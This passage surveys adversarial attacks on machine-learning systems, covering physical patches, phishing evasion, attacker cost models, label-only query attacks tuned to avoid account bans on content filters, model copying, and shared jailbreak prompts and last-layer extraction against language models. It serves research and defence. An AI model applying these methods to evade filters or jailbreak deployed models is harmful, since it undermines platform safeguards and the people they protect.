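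Niederhut gives several reasons why the copying may be at fault. The designs may have lost detail when they were shrunk to fit a conference paper. His own pattern's success rate fell from 89 to 7 per cent when he reduced the video frames to a quarter of their width and height, although that shrinks the whole scene and not just the artwork. One of the copies also seems to have been smaller than the original. In a separate test, a patch hid its wearer in 43 per cent of frames at full size but in only 22 per cent when printed smaller. His printing company also had trouble printing squares at the right size.

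So the experiment is weak evidence that the original results were wrong. It is better evidence of how well copied attacks work, because people who copy them would face the same problems with screenshots and print shops. A designer could remove some of these problems by sharing the original file with printing instructions, but a shirt made for YOLOv2 would presumably still fail against Faster R-CNN.

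Patches also transferred poorly between detectors in more recent work. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) optimised patches against YOLOv2 and pasted them into photographs of people. They measured the damage by average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, and scaled it so that every detector scored 100 without a patch. One of their best patches cut the score to 16 on YOLOv2 and 34 on a small version of the later YOLOv5. It cut the score only to 78 on the largest YOLOv5, where a patch of random noise cut it to 88.

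Bagley and colleagues then tried the patches on unfamiliar detectors in the physical world and write that the results were "not good enough to be reported". They give no numbers, so readers cannot tell whether the patches failed completely or just did worse than hoped. Papers rarely mention such failures. If other groups have left out similar results, published success rates make shared patches look more dangerous than they are.

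### Printing, distance, angle and light

Even a patch made for the right model can fail on a real object. Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed them from many positions. They had computed each patch for that object and for the classifier they tested it on, which made success much easier than it would be for someone using a copied patch. Overall, the patches produced the chosen wrong answer 45 per cent of the time.

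| Distance | Angle under 15° | Angle of 15–45° | Angle over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 metres | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 metres | 24.7% | 20.2% | No figure |

Beyond three metres, the success rate fell to between 20 and 25 per cent. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers three metres in about a fifth of a second, so patches like these would do little on a road. But success depends on how large the patch appears in the picture, so a bigger patch or a longer lens would extend the range.

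At a steep angle, the patches failed close up but worked better than from the front at one to three metres. The reason is unclear. One guess is that a single easy object dominated that group of photographs, since there were only seven objects.

Yuan and Zhang also checked how well a common digital test predicts physical results. In this test, a program warps a flat picture of the patch and pastes it into the scene. The average predicted success rate was 52 per cent, reasonably close to the real 45 per cent. For close views at steep angles, the test predicted 60 per cent, but the real rate was 0.2 per cent.

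Bagley and colleagues used life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities to keep the pose constant, and showed the patches on a screen to avoid reprinting them. The patches' effect tended to weaken with distance between two and nine metres, but with large jumps that the team could not fully explain. When real people held the patches and moved about, they failed to work in most of the positions tested.

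Light can matter as much as distance, as it did for the plate border. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, found a less consistent effect when they put printed patches on car roofs and filmed them from above. They measured how much of the detector's normal confidence that a car was present remained with the patch in place. For a grey car parked in a side street, about 25 per cent remained in both sun and shade. For a white car in the same street, 29 per cent remained in sun and 20 per cent in shade, but in a sunny car park 75 per cent remained. Du and colleagues had optimised separate patches for the two places, so the patch's weak effect in the car park was not due to using one made for somewhere else.

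Du and colleagues also tried laying patches on the ground around a car. These worked better than a roof patch in digital tests but worse when printed, so someone who downloaded the design with the best digital score would have printed the less effective one. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, again found in new digital tests that patches around the car reduced the detector's confidence more, by 86 per cent against 73 for the roof. They suggest that the physical results from Du and colleagues differed because a roof patch stays lined up with the car, while patches on the ground are easily misplaced or partly hidden.

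A whole product can also be harder to fool than the model inside it. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), commercial traffic-sign recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A patch meant to hide a sign must therefore work every time the system might detect the sign. If a patch hid the sign 90 per cent of the time and the system had 20 independent chances to detect it, the patch would succeed on only 12 per cent of drives. Successive video frames are similar, so the chances are not independent and the true figure could be much higher. The same memory presumably helps an attacker who wants the system to report a sign that isn't there, since one false detection may be enough.

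### What defenders can do with a published patch

The people who maintain the target can download a shared patch too. They can paste it into their training photographs, keep the correct labels and train the model to ignore it. They can also search incoming images for the known pattern, which is much easier than recognising a new attack. Pintor and colleagues released their patches for defenders, so that developers could check a new model quickly without running an optimisation.

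This limits *n* in the cost formula. If the maker of a plate reader learns of the $3,000 patch and blocks it after 100 uses, the average cost per use stops falling at $35, and someone has to pay for a new design. The second design should be cheaper, because the designer already has the code. The defense may also be slow to take effect, because a manufacturer can fix its software in a week and still have thousands of old roadside cameras that nobody updates.

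It is less clear how far training on one patch protects against the next. An attacker can start the optimisation from different random pixels or aim at a different wrong answer, and Brown and colleagues disguised their patch as a tie-dye peace sign with little loss of effect. Pintor and colleagues tested ready-made patches on three classifiers that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images, in this case images with small perturbations and no patches. The classifiers almost never gave the attacker's chosen answer (at most 0.5 per cent of the time), but the patches still cut their accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points.

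### Jailbreak prompts and a Go strategy

Jailbreak prompts are easier to share than patches, because text can be copied exactly and doesn't depend on viewing angle. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Anything Now*, studied 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective succeeded about 95 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. Enthusiasts did some of the work of developing the prompts, with 28 accounts improving theirs over more than 100 days, and readers could then copy the results with almost no effort or expense.

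Those models are now old, but ready-made wording still works on some newer ones. The templates that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested in 2026 jailbroke one small open model on most requests, though the leading commercial services may well resist them better. A company that hosts its own model can block a known prompt for every user at once, but it can't do that for an open model that people have already downloaded. A prompt that works on a downloaded model may keep working as long as anyone runs it.

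In the game of Go, a computer found an attack that a person then carried out by hand. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it was poor at Go in general. It got KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect until it was too late.

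Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. The method also worked against other leading Go programs. As with a patch, the computationally demanding search was already done, but reusing the attack still took some effort. Someone who had never played Go could print a sticker but would struggle to lead KataGo into the trap.

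KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none held against a newly trained attacker, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations of the ring trick. A player who had memorised the old version might therefore lose to the updated program, but someone who could pay to train a new attacker would probably still find a way to win.

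## What real attackers do, and why cheap attacks prevail

Researchers made the patches and the Go attack, so those results show what is possible but not what criminals do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of real attacks on systems that companies use every day. Some of the team worked at Meta and the security firm Norton, so they could describe defences that outsiders rarely see. They found many people trying to fool machine learning, mostly with simple tricks.

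### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. A cybersecurity company gave researchers records from its commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to recognise features such as logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector gave an uncertain score to 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others were just unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

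| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlapping or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades, and anyone with an image editor can blur a logo.

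Apruzzese and colleagues can't rule out that somebody used gradients to compute one of these pages, but they think it unlikely, because an attacker would prefer simple methods that work to ones that need more computing. That reason is weak, since the computing often costs only cents. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave a better one in an online discussion that they reproduce. He said the optimisation is cheap and the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale. Nobody tested the bet, and Berlin has an interest in his company's reputation, but he is surely right that labour costs more than processor time.

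### The defences around the model

Facebook's system for stopping spam shows why fooling a classifier may not be enough. It has four layers:

1. **Automation** checks whether a program is acting in place of a person.
2. **Access** looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. **Activity** looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very fast.
4. **Application** examines the content itself, for example with a classifier for nudity.

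Most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers like those in the application layer. If each of the four layers independently let half of all spam through, about 6 per cent would get past them all. A perfect attack on the content classifier would raise this only to 12.5 per cent, and the spammer could do equally well by finding a better source of accounts.

Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, demand a puzzle, or wait, and it may respond differently to the same post at different times, so spammers find it hard to learn from failures. They also earn very little from each post, so they need to post a lot, which exposes them to the first three layers. A patient person who posts rarely and imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect few spammers to bother for so little money.

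### Two contests

Simple methods also did well in contests where the organisers recorded what people tried. In a 2020 contest, entrants had to disguise 50 malicious programs without breaking them. The winners hid the malicious code inside other programs and got every sample past every detector. One of those detectors had won the defensive half of the contest and stopped 77 per cent of the malware that entrants submitted.

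A 2021 contest asked people to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors missed them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, and the organisers ranked them by fewest queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries and finished on day 42. A person working alone came third with 608 queries but finished on day 12. The fourth team used 9,982, probably because it automated the work.

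Counting queries therefore makes the winners look the most efficient, although they may have worked the longest. Their hours are unknown, since they did not submit anything until day 31. They also relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work, which a query count doesn't measure. The rules rewarded contestants for using fewer queries, so the ranking is a poor guide to which attack a criminal in a hurry would choose.

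### Hiding an intrusion

A network intrusion detection system watches traffic for signs of a break-in. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that an intruder would struggle to use gradients against one. Other software first turns the packets into numbers, such as the length of the longest packet, which the model takes as input. A gradient shows which numbers to change, but the intruder then has to send real packets that produce those numbers and still carry out the break-in.

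The intruder also can't see the system's output, so elShehaby and Matrawy consider attacks that don't need it the most practical. The intruder can change the traffic at random, which takes no knowledge of the model but gives inconsistent results, or attack a substitute model, which needs training data similar to the target's. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, regular retraining on recent data made gradient attacks less effective, even when the new data contained no adversarial examples.

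These arguments are about what is feasible, not what intruders actually did. They are much weaker when the attacker is a dishonest employee who can read the system's alerts.

### What researchers and companies pay attention to

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89 per cent considered only neural networks. Images were the test data in 63 per cent, while only 5 per cent dealt with malware, phishing or intrusions. Nearly 80 per cent attacked a model by itself, without the software that would normally surround it. Over a quarter didn't mention costs. Only three papers gave a price in dollars, which covered expenses such as equipment and queries but not labour.

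This work may still be useful, since a weakness in a model can matter before anyone exploits it. But the work can't show how often people attack deployed systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) likewise warns that the threats academics study do not always reflect how people use AI in practice.

Companies have mostly given these attacks low priority. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, which Apruzzese and colleagues summarise, most didn't know how to respond to attacks on their models. When other researchers asked practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, the general answer was "Why do so?" This is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because companies that don't know what to look for are unlikely to notice attacks. Forecasts that attacks would become common are also poorly supported. The consultancy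 Gartner predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples, but nothing in the case studies suggests a share anywhere near that.

### When an attack is worth making

An attacker who wants money should go ahead if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

$$pG > C_{\text{prep}} + C_{\text{exec}} + qL$$

Here *p* is the probability of success and *G* is the gain from it. *C*<sub>prep</sub> is the cost of preparing the attack, *C*<sub>exec</sub> is the cost of carrying it out, *q* is the probability of punishment, and *L* is the attacker's loss if punished.

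Suppose one attack costs $1 and works 20 per cent of the time, while another costs $1,000 and works 90 per cent of the time. Without any risk of punishment, the expected profits from a single attempt are:

| Gain from success | Profit from the $1 attack | Profit from the $1,000 attack |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $19 | −$910 |
| $1,000 | $199 | −$100 |
| $10,000 | $1,999 | $8,000 |

For a single attempt, the $1,000 attack is the better choice only if success is worth more than about $1,427. Even when success is worth more than that, an attacker who can try again may prefer the $1 attack. Eleven attempts cost at most $11 and have a 91 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. Often they won't be, because a detector that ignores a printed patch once will probably ignore it again.

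When the risk of punishment adds an expected loss of more than about $284 to each attempt, as a 3 per cent chance of losing $10,000 would, the $1,000 attack costs less per success. So the expensive attack makes sense when the prize is large and the attacker has only one chance, or when every failure is dangerous.

### Attacking everyone or attacking one person

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) used similar reasoning to explain why only a small fraction of internet users seemed to come to harm each year, even though close to two billion people were online in 2010 and many had very poor security. This is puzzling under the picture security experts often have, in which a single defender faces an attacker who will try everything, so one weak point is fatal.

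Herley starts by distinguishing scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on his 2010 talk, gives the example of phishing, where sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million once the equipment is in place.

Suppose an attacker spends $2,000 on a mass mailing to a million people, fools one in 10,000 and earns $100 from each victim. The attacker makes a profit of $8,000. An attacker who instead spends $200 of effort on each target and succeeds half the time must earn more than $400 per victim to profit, and would lose money on victims worth $100.

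Suppose one person in a thousand is worth $10,000. If the attacker can identify these people, each attempt on one of them brings an average profit of $4,800. If not, the attacker must choose victims at random and loses an average of about $145 per attempt, because the average person is worth only about $110. This is why Herley says that targeting is profitable only when value is both visible and very concentrated.

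*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. An attacker may easily learn one dog's name, but learning a million would cost far more than the names are worth. Many users with this weakness therefore escape attack.

An attack computed with gradients can be either scalable or targeted in Herley's sense. A computed patch that worked on every plate reader would be highly scalable, since each new user would only have to print it. The border that Kalidasu and Ganapathy made for a single plate is targeted, even though it was cheap. A carefully researched phone call to a company's accountant is also targeted, and it needs no computing.

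The argument applies best to people who attack for money and have many possible victims. A jealous former partner cares about one person and may spend far more than any thief would. States also have aims that are hard to value in money. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* similarly argues that planning for every possible attack is unsuitable for ordinary internet crime but appropriate for systems that need very high assurance.

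### Are shared patches common?

The claims that criminals like cheap methods and that a shared patch is cheap do not establish that shared patches are common, and the amount of evidence for each of these three claims is very different.

Together, the phishing pages, Facebook's experience and Berlin's remarks are good evidence that cheap attacks are common in phishing and spam. They don't show what share of all attacks are cheap, since the researchers chose the 100 phishing pages because they looked like attempts at evasion.

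**Reusable attacks** also seem to be common online. Criminals use ready-made phishing kits, and the collection of 1,405 jailbreak prompts shows that people actively share prompts that work. Phishers have been distorting logos for decades, but they share an idea, which each can apply to a new page without copying a computed pattern. None of these sources measures how many attacks are copies.

The claim that printed patches are common in crime has no comparable support. The phishing, spam and malware cases are all digital. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six, and they found no real incident caused by adversarial examples, printed or otherwise. The search is four years old and used few keywords,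 so it could have missed a patch that a reporter described in other words.

The decision rule also gives some reason to doubt it. A printed patch is cheap, but mud is cheaper for hiding a plate, and copied patches did so badly on unfamiliar detectors that one is unlikely to work. A patch would be more attractive where the attacker can't cover the object, or where an obvious cover would attract a guard's attention.

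### Attacks that nobody notices

All of this evidence over-represents attacks that somebody noticed. The phishing study is especially prone to this bias because it examined only pages with uncertain scores. If an attack had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the page would never have reached the analysts.

The possible error is large. Suppose analysts notice half of all crude attacks but only 1 per cent of computed ones, and they find 100 crude attacks and no computed ones. There were probably about 200 crude attacks, but there could also have been 300 computed ones, since the chance of missing all 300 is about 5 per cent. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so a count of zero is, on its own, little evidence that computed attacks are rare. The economic argument gives a separate reason to expect few of them, as long as crude tricks keep working and engineering stays expensive.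 Engineering may already be less expensive than in 2022, given that AI assistants wrote all the code for the plate border.

In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied ten months of phishing messages that passed every security layer at five companies but that recipients reported. They say sophisticated evasion is becoming more common, and they had to build special software to get past cloaking, in which a site hides its phishing page from security scanners. Cloaking takes skill but doesn't require computing a model's gradients. Their sample leaves out any message that fooled both the companies' security software and the recipient.

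An attacker also doesn't need gradients to search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat. Defenders who hear that real attackers don't compute gradients might wrongly conclude that they are safe from optimised attacks.

How much a company should spend on defending against such attacks depends on how much it would lose to them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with one that resists attacks but makes more mistakes on other inputs. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model works, and that the resistant model is equally accurate on attacks and other inputs. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate when not attacked, 1 per cent of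 inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the resistant model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05 per cent. They conclude that most companies have no immediate need for a resistant model, even before counting the extra cost of training it.

But if a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the same calculation makes the resistant model worth using even if it is only about 47 per cent accurate. Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ this much, for example when a fraudster gets a loan approved and moves the money to a country that won't help recover it. A bank therefore has reason to prepare for an attack it has never seen, while a shop that uses a model to sort its holiday photographs probably doesn't.

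Defenders can also prepare for attacks by using simpler models. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of intrusion detectors against attackers with full access to the model. Detectors with fewer layers and input features were generally harder to fool. One simple model resisted attacks better than deeper models trained on adversarial examples, took less time to train and still detected nearly all ordinary intrusions.

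## Attacks that query the target model

The people who made the plate border and the toaster patch used a model's weights to compute them. Outsiders can rarely get the weights of a working system, but they can often send it inputs and see the outputs. When Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work on AI systems what outsiders could access, only 4.1 per cent described a system open to a white-box attack, which requires the weights. The share rose to 34.6 per cent when the weights weren't required. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through LinkedIn and chat groups, so the exact shares are unreliable, but the gap is wide.

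### Learning from scores

A service that checks images may return a score with each answer, such as a probability of 0.81 that a picture breaks the rules. An attacker can then estimate the gradient by changing the picture and seeing how the score moves. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so changing them one at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for a single gradient. An attacker who has the model's weights can get the same gradient from one computation.

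A method called natural evolution strategies changes all the numbers at once, in random directions:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Here *x* is the current picture, *F* the score the attacker wants to raise, *u*<sub>i</sub> a random pattern over the whole picture, *σ* the strength of the pattern and *n* the number of patterns. The attacker sends one query with each pattern added and one with it subtracted. If the score for "allowed" is 0.21 with the pattern added and 0.19 with it subtracted, adding the pattern raises the score slightly, so it gets a small positive weight in the average. A pattern that makes no difference gets zero weight. With 50 patterns for each estimate and 100 steps, the attack takes 10,000 queries.

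Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without gradients altogether. Their program works by trial and error:

1. It covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and shifts the colours in each stripe up or down at random by the full amount *ε*.
2. It picks a square at a random place and shifts the colours there up or down, again as far as the limit allows.
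3. It sends the picture to the model, and keeps the change if the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer has shrunk.
4. It goes on with smaller and smaller squares, and stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer.

In the standard schedule of 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves eight times. If the first squares are 50 pixels wide, the last are about 3.

On ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, this attack cut the average number of queries by a factor of 1.8 to 3 compared with the best earlier attack of the same kind. It even beat some white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. A search that never uses gradients also gets round defences that make gradients misleading without making the model harder to fool.

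### Learning from labels alone

A filter may only accept or reject a picture, without giving a score. Most small changes to a rejected picture then teach the attacker nothing, because the answer stays the same. Small changes are informative only at the boundary, where the model is about to switch from one answer to the other. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, built their attack around this:

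1. **Start with a failure.** The attacker finds any altered version of the picture that the model gets wrong. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, the program does this by adding random noise until the label changes. The result may look terrible.
2. **Find the boundary.** The program blends the noisy picture with the original, half and half, and checks the answer. It then halves the remaining gap again and again. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance.
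3. **Estimate its direction.** The program adds many faint random patterns to the picture at the boundary and records which of them fool the model.
4. **Step.** It moves the picture in the direction that fools the model most reliably, shortening the step if the model gets the new picture right.
5. **Repeat.** It goes back towards the original until it meets the boundary again, now at a closer point.

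The estimate in the third step is

$$\widetilde{\nabla S}(x_t,\delta)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where *x*<sub>t</sub> is the picture at the boundary, *u*<sub>b</sub> one of *B* random patterns and *δ* its strength. The value of *φ* is +1 if the model gets the picture wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The sum therefore adds the patterns that fool the model and subtracts the others.

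The attacker starts with a picture that already fools the model and uses queries to make it look more like the original. A query count therefore means little without the size of the remaining alteration. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, ran several label-only attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, and counted the queries needed to shrink the median alteration to a set size.

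| Attack | Median alteration | Queries | Queries that the model still got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value in the picture change by up to about 3 per cent of its range. An ℓ2 change of 10, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about 2.6 per cent of its range. Half the pictures still needed a larger change when the count stopped.

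In 2019, Carlini and colleagues said black-box attacks could easily exceed 100,000 queries. The numbers in the table are far lower, partly because methods have improved and partly because the count stops once the alteration reaches a set size. The original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably, but only 4,555 to reach the size used in the table.

### Money and time

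Services that analyse images usually charge by the query. The table assumes $1.50 per thousand queries, which may differ from what a given provider charges today.

| Queries | Cost | Time at one a second | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 328 | $0.49 | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| 1,752 | $2.63 | 29 minutes | 18 days |
| 10,000 | $15 | 2.8 hours | 100 days |
| 100,000 | $150 | 28 hours | 2.7 years |
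| 1,000,000 | $1,500 | 12 days | 27 years |

Even at ten times this price, 10,000 queries would cost $150, a few hours of an expert's pay. The rate limit matters much more. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, so a customer could have sent 10,000 in under six minutes. Someone testing pictures on a site that accepts 100 uploads a day would need 100 days. Twenty accounts would cut that to five days, unless the site checks identity documents and allows only one account per person. With that check in place, the limit stops a rich attacker almost as well as a poor one, because even a rich attacker has to find other people willing to lend their names.

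Grosse and colleagues found that query limits tend to be either tight or absent. About 16 per cent of respondents said an outsider could send fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit. Only 13 per cent gave a figure in between. Between 24 and 29 per cent of respondents allowed enough queries for RayS, which would need 328 if their models were as easy to fool as ResNet-50.

### Queries that get an account closed

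A person who uploads holiday photographs to a social network attracts no attention, while someone who uploads forbidden pictures may lose the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count the two kinds of query separately:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

*Q*<sub>total</sub> is the number of queries, and *c*<sub>0</sub> is the basic cost of each. *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> is the number of queries that the filter flags as bad, and *c*<sub>flagged</sub> is the extra cost of each flagged query. In every attack in the ResNet-50 test, at least half the queries got the label that the attacker was trying to avoid, so a filter would have flagged them.

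In 2023, Facebook's published rules restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Users could also put up to 1,000 photographs in an album. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from rules like these that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. If an account lasts for seven flagged pictures, HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries use up about 136 accounts. At an assumed $5 each, those accounts would cost $680, while the attack's queries would cost $2.63 on a paid service. An attacker willing to wait out the one-day restriction could get more queries from each account.

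They then looked for ways to get fewer queries flagged. The eggs in their title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, while breaking as few eggs as possible. Here a flagged query is a broken egg. An attacker can find the boundary by starting from a picture that the filter accepts and moving towards the original in tiny steps until the filter objects. With 10,000 possible positions, the choices are:

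| Way of searching | Most queries needed | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the gap | 14 | About 7 |
| Tiny steps from the accepted side | 10,000 | 1 |
| Large steps, then tiny ones | 200 | 2 |

Changes of this kind cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, depending on the attack. For RayS, the reduction took relatively few extra queries. On a commercial detector of nude images, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the modified version needed 311, with 79 flagged. Under the seven-violation rule, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. The alterations to the images were noticeable, four times as large as in the ResNet-50 test, and the detector was a paid service that is meant to receive such pictures and doesn't ban anyone for sending them. The test therefore shows that the attack can fool a real model, but not that it would get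 past a real platform's enforcement.

HopSkipJump was much harder to improve, because it uses over 90 per cent of its queries to estimate directions and hardly any to search. On ResNet-50, the modified version made about 340 fewer flagged queries but over a million more ordinary ones, or roughly 3,300 for each flagged query it avoided. It is therefore cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than roughly 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. The estimate of that ratio covers the whole range from 1,000 to 10,000, so it is unclear which version a sensible attacker would choose.

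Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that sending a million ordinary queries also takes resources. X, formerly Twitter, allowed 2,400 posts a day, so an attacker who opened a new account at each daily limit would need about 400 accounts for the ordinary queries alone. Their method lets the attacker set how many ordinary queries a flagged query counts as. If it counts as nine, the search tests a point a tenth of the way from the accepted picture to the original, instead of the midpoint. To estimate directions, the method samples slightly inside the accepted region so that fewer samples get flagged, and it gives more weight to the flagged ones.

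When flagged queries cost 100 or 1,000 times as much as ordinary ones, the new way of estimating directions produced an alteration about 40 per cent smaller for the same total cost. When they cost two or five times as much, the gains were small. Salmani and colleagues tested only models in the laboratory, so they based their costs, as Debenedetti and colleagues did, on platforms' rules rather than on anyone's experience of paying them.

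The formula also assigns the same cost to every flagged query. Under a seven-violation rule, flagged queries cost little until the seventh, which costs a lot. This favours an attacker who can spread the queries over many accounts, but a platform that links accounts by device or payment card may close them all at once.

### Looking for related queries

An attack of this kind sends hundreds of near copies of one picture, which is unusual even if the filter flags none of them. A service can keep a compact record of recent inputs and refuse a new one that is too similar, and it can also suspend the account. The modified attacks are especially vulnerable to these checks because they avoid flagged queries by sending many more unflagged ones, and Debenedetti and colleagues did not design them to evade detection of this kind.

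Strict checks annoy honest users, because people often upload ten shots of the same scene. Attackers can also adapt, for example by making their queries less alike, though this usually makes each query less informative. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, found that recent defences of this type were highly vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. Even so, a check adds expert time to an otherwise automatic attack if the attacker has to work out how the check operates. No check helps if the model runs on the attacker's own device, because the defender never sees the queries.

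### Copying the model

An attacker can also use queries to build a copy of the target, rather than to attack one picture at a time. The attacker sends the target many pictures, records the answers and trains a substitute model to give the same ones. Once the copy exists, the attacker can run any number of gradient steps on it without further queries, and the target's owner sees nothing until the finished attack arrives.

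In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Most of the experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, and many used between 10,000 and 50,000, which would cost $15 to $75 at $1.50 per thousand. Attackers who have no real pictures and must generate artificial ones usually need millions of queries, which cost thousands of dollars. RayS would use about 30,000 queries on 91 pictures, so copying the model makes sense for someone who wants to fool it many times.

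The review distinguishes the number of queries an attack needs from the query budget, which is the number the attacker can send. The budget may depend on the service's limits, the attacker's money or a monitoring system that cuts off suspicious customers, in one case after as few as 100 queries. Papers often report the budget as if it were the number needed, even though the copy might have stopped improving earlier. The necessary queries may therefore cost less than $75. But Oliynyk and colleagues treat the price of queries as only a lower bound on the total cost, because the attacker also has to choose a design for the copy, train it and adjust the settings.

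A copy that labels ordinary photographs just as the target does may still have a different decision boundary, and an attack computed on the copy may then fail against the target. Only 12 of the papers report how often attacks computed on the copy also fooled the target, and their results are hard to compare because the alterations they allow vary from 1 to 90 per cent of the pixel range. Most of the targets were small classifiers of tiny pictures, and a bank's or social network's model might take many more queries to copy. Copying a filter for forbidden images also means sending it forbidden images, which carries the same risk to the account.

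The best-known price for extracting part of a language model is for its last layer, a small part of the model that turns its internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered this layer from two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The layer's size also revealed how many internal numbers each model uses, 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found this number for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

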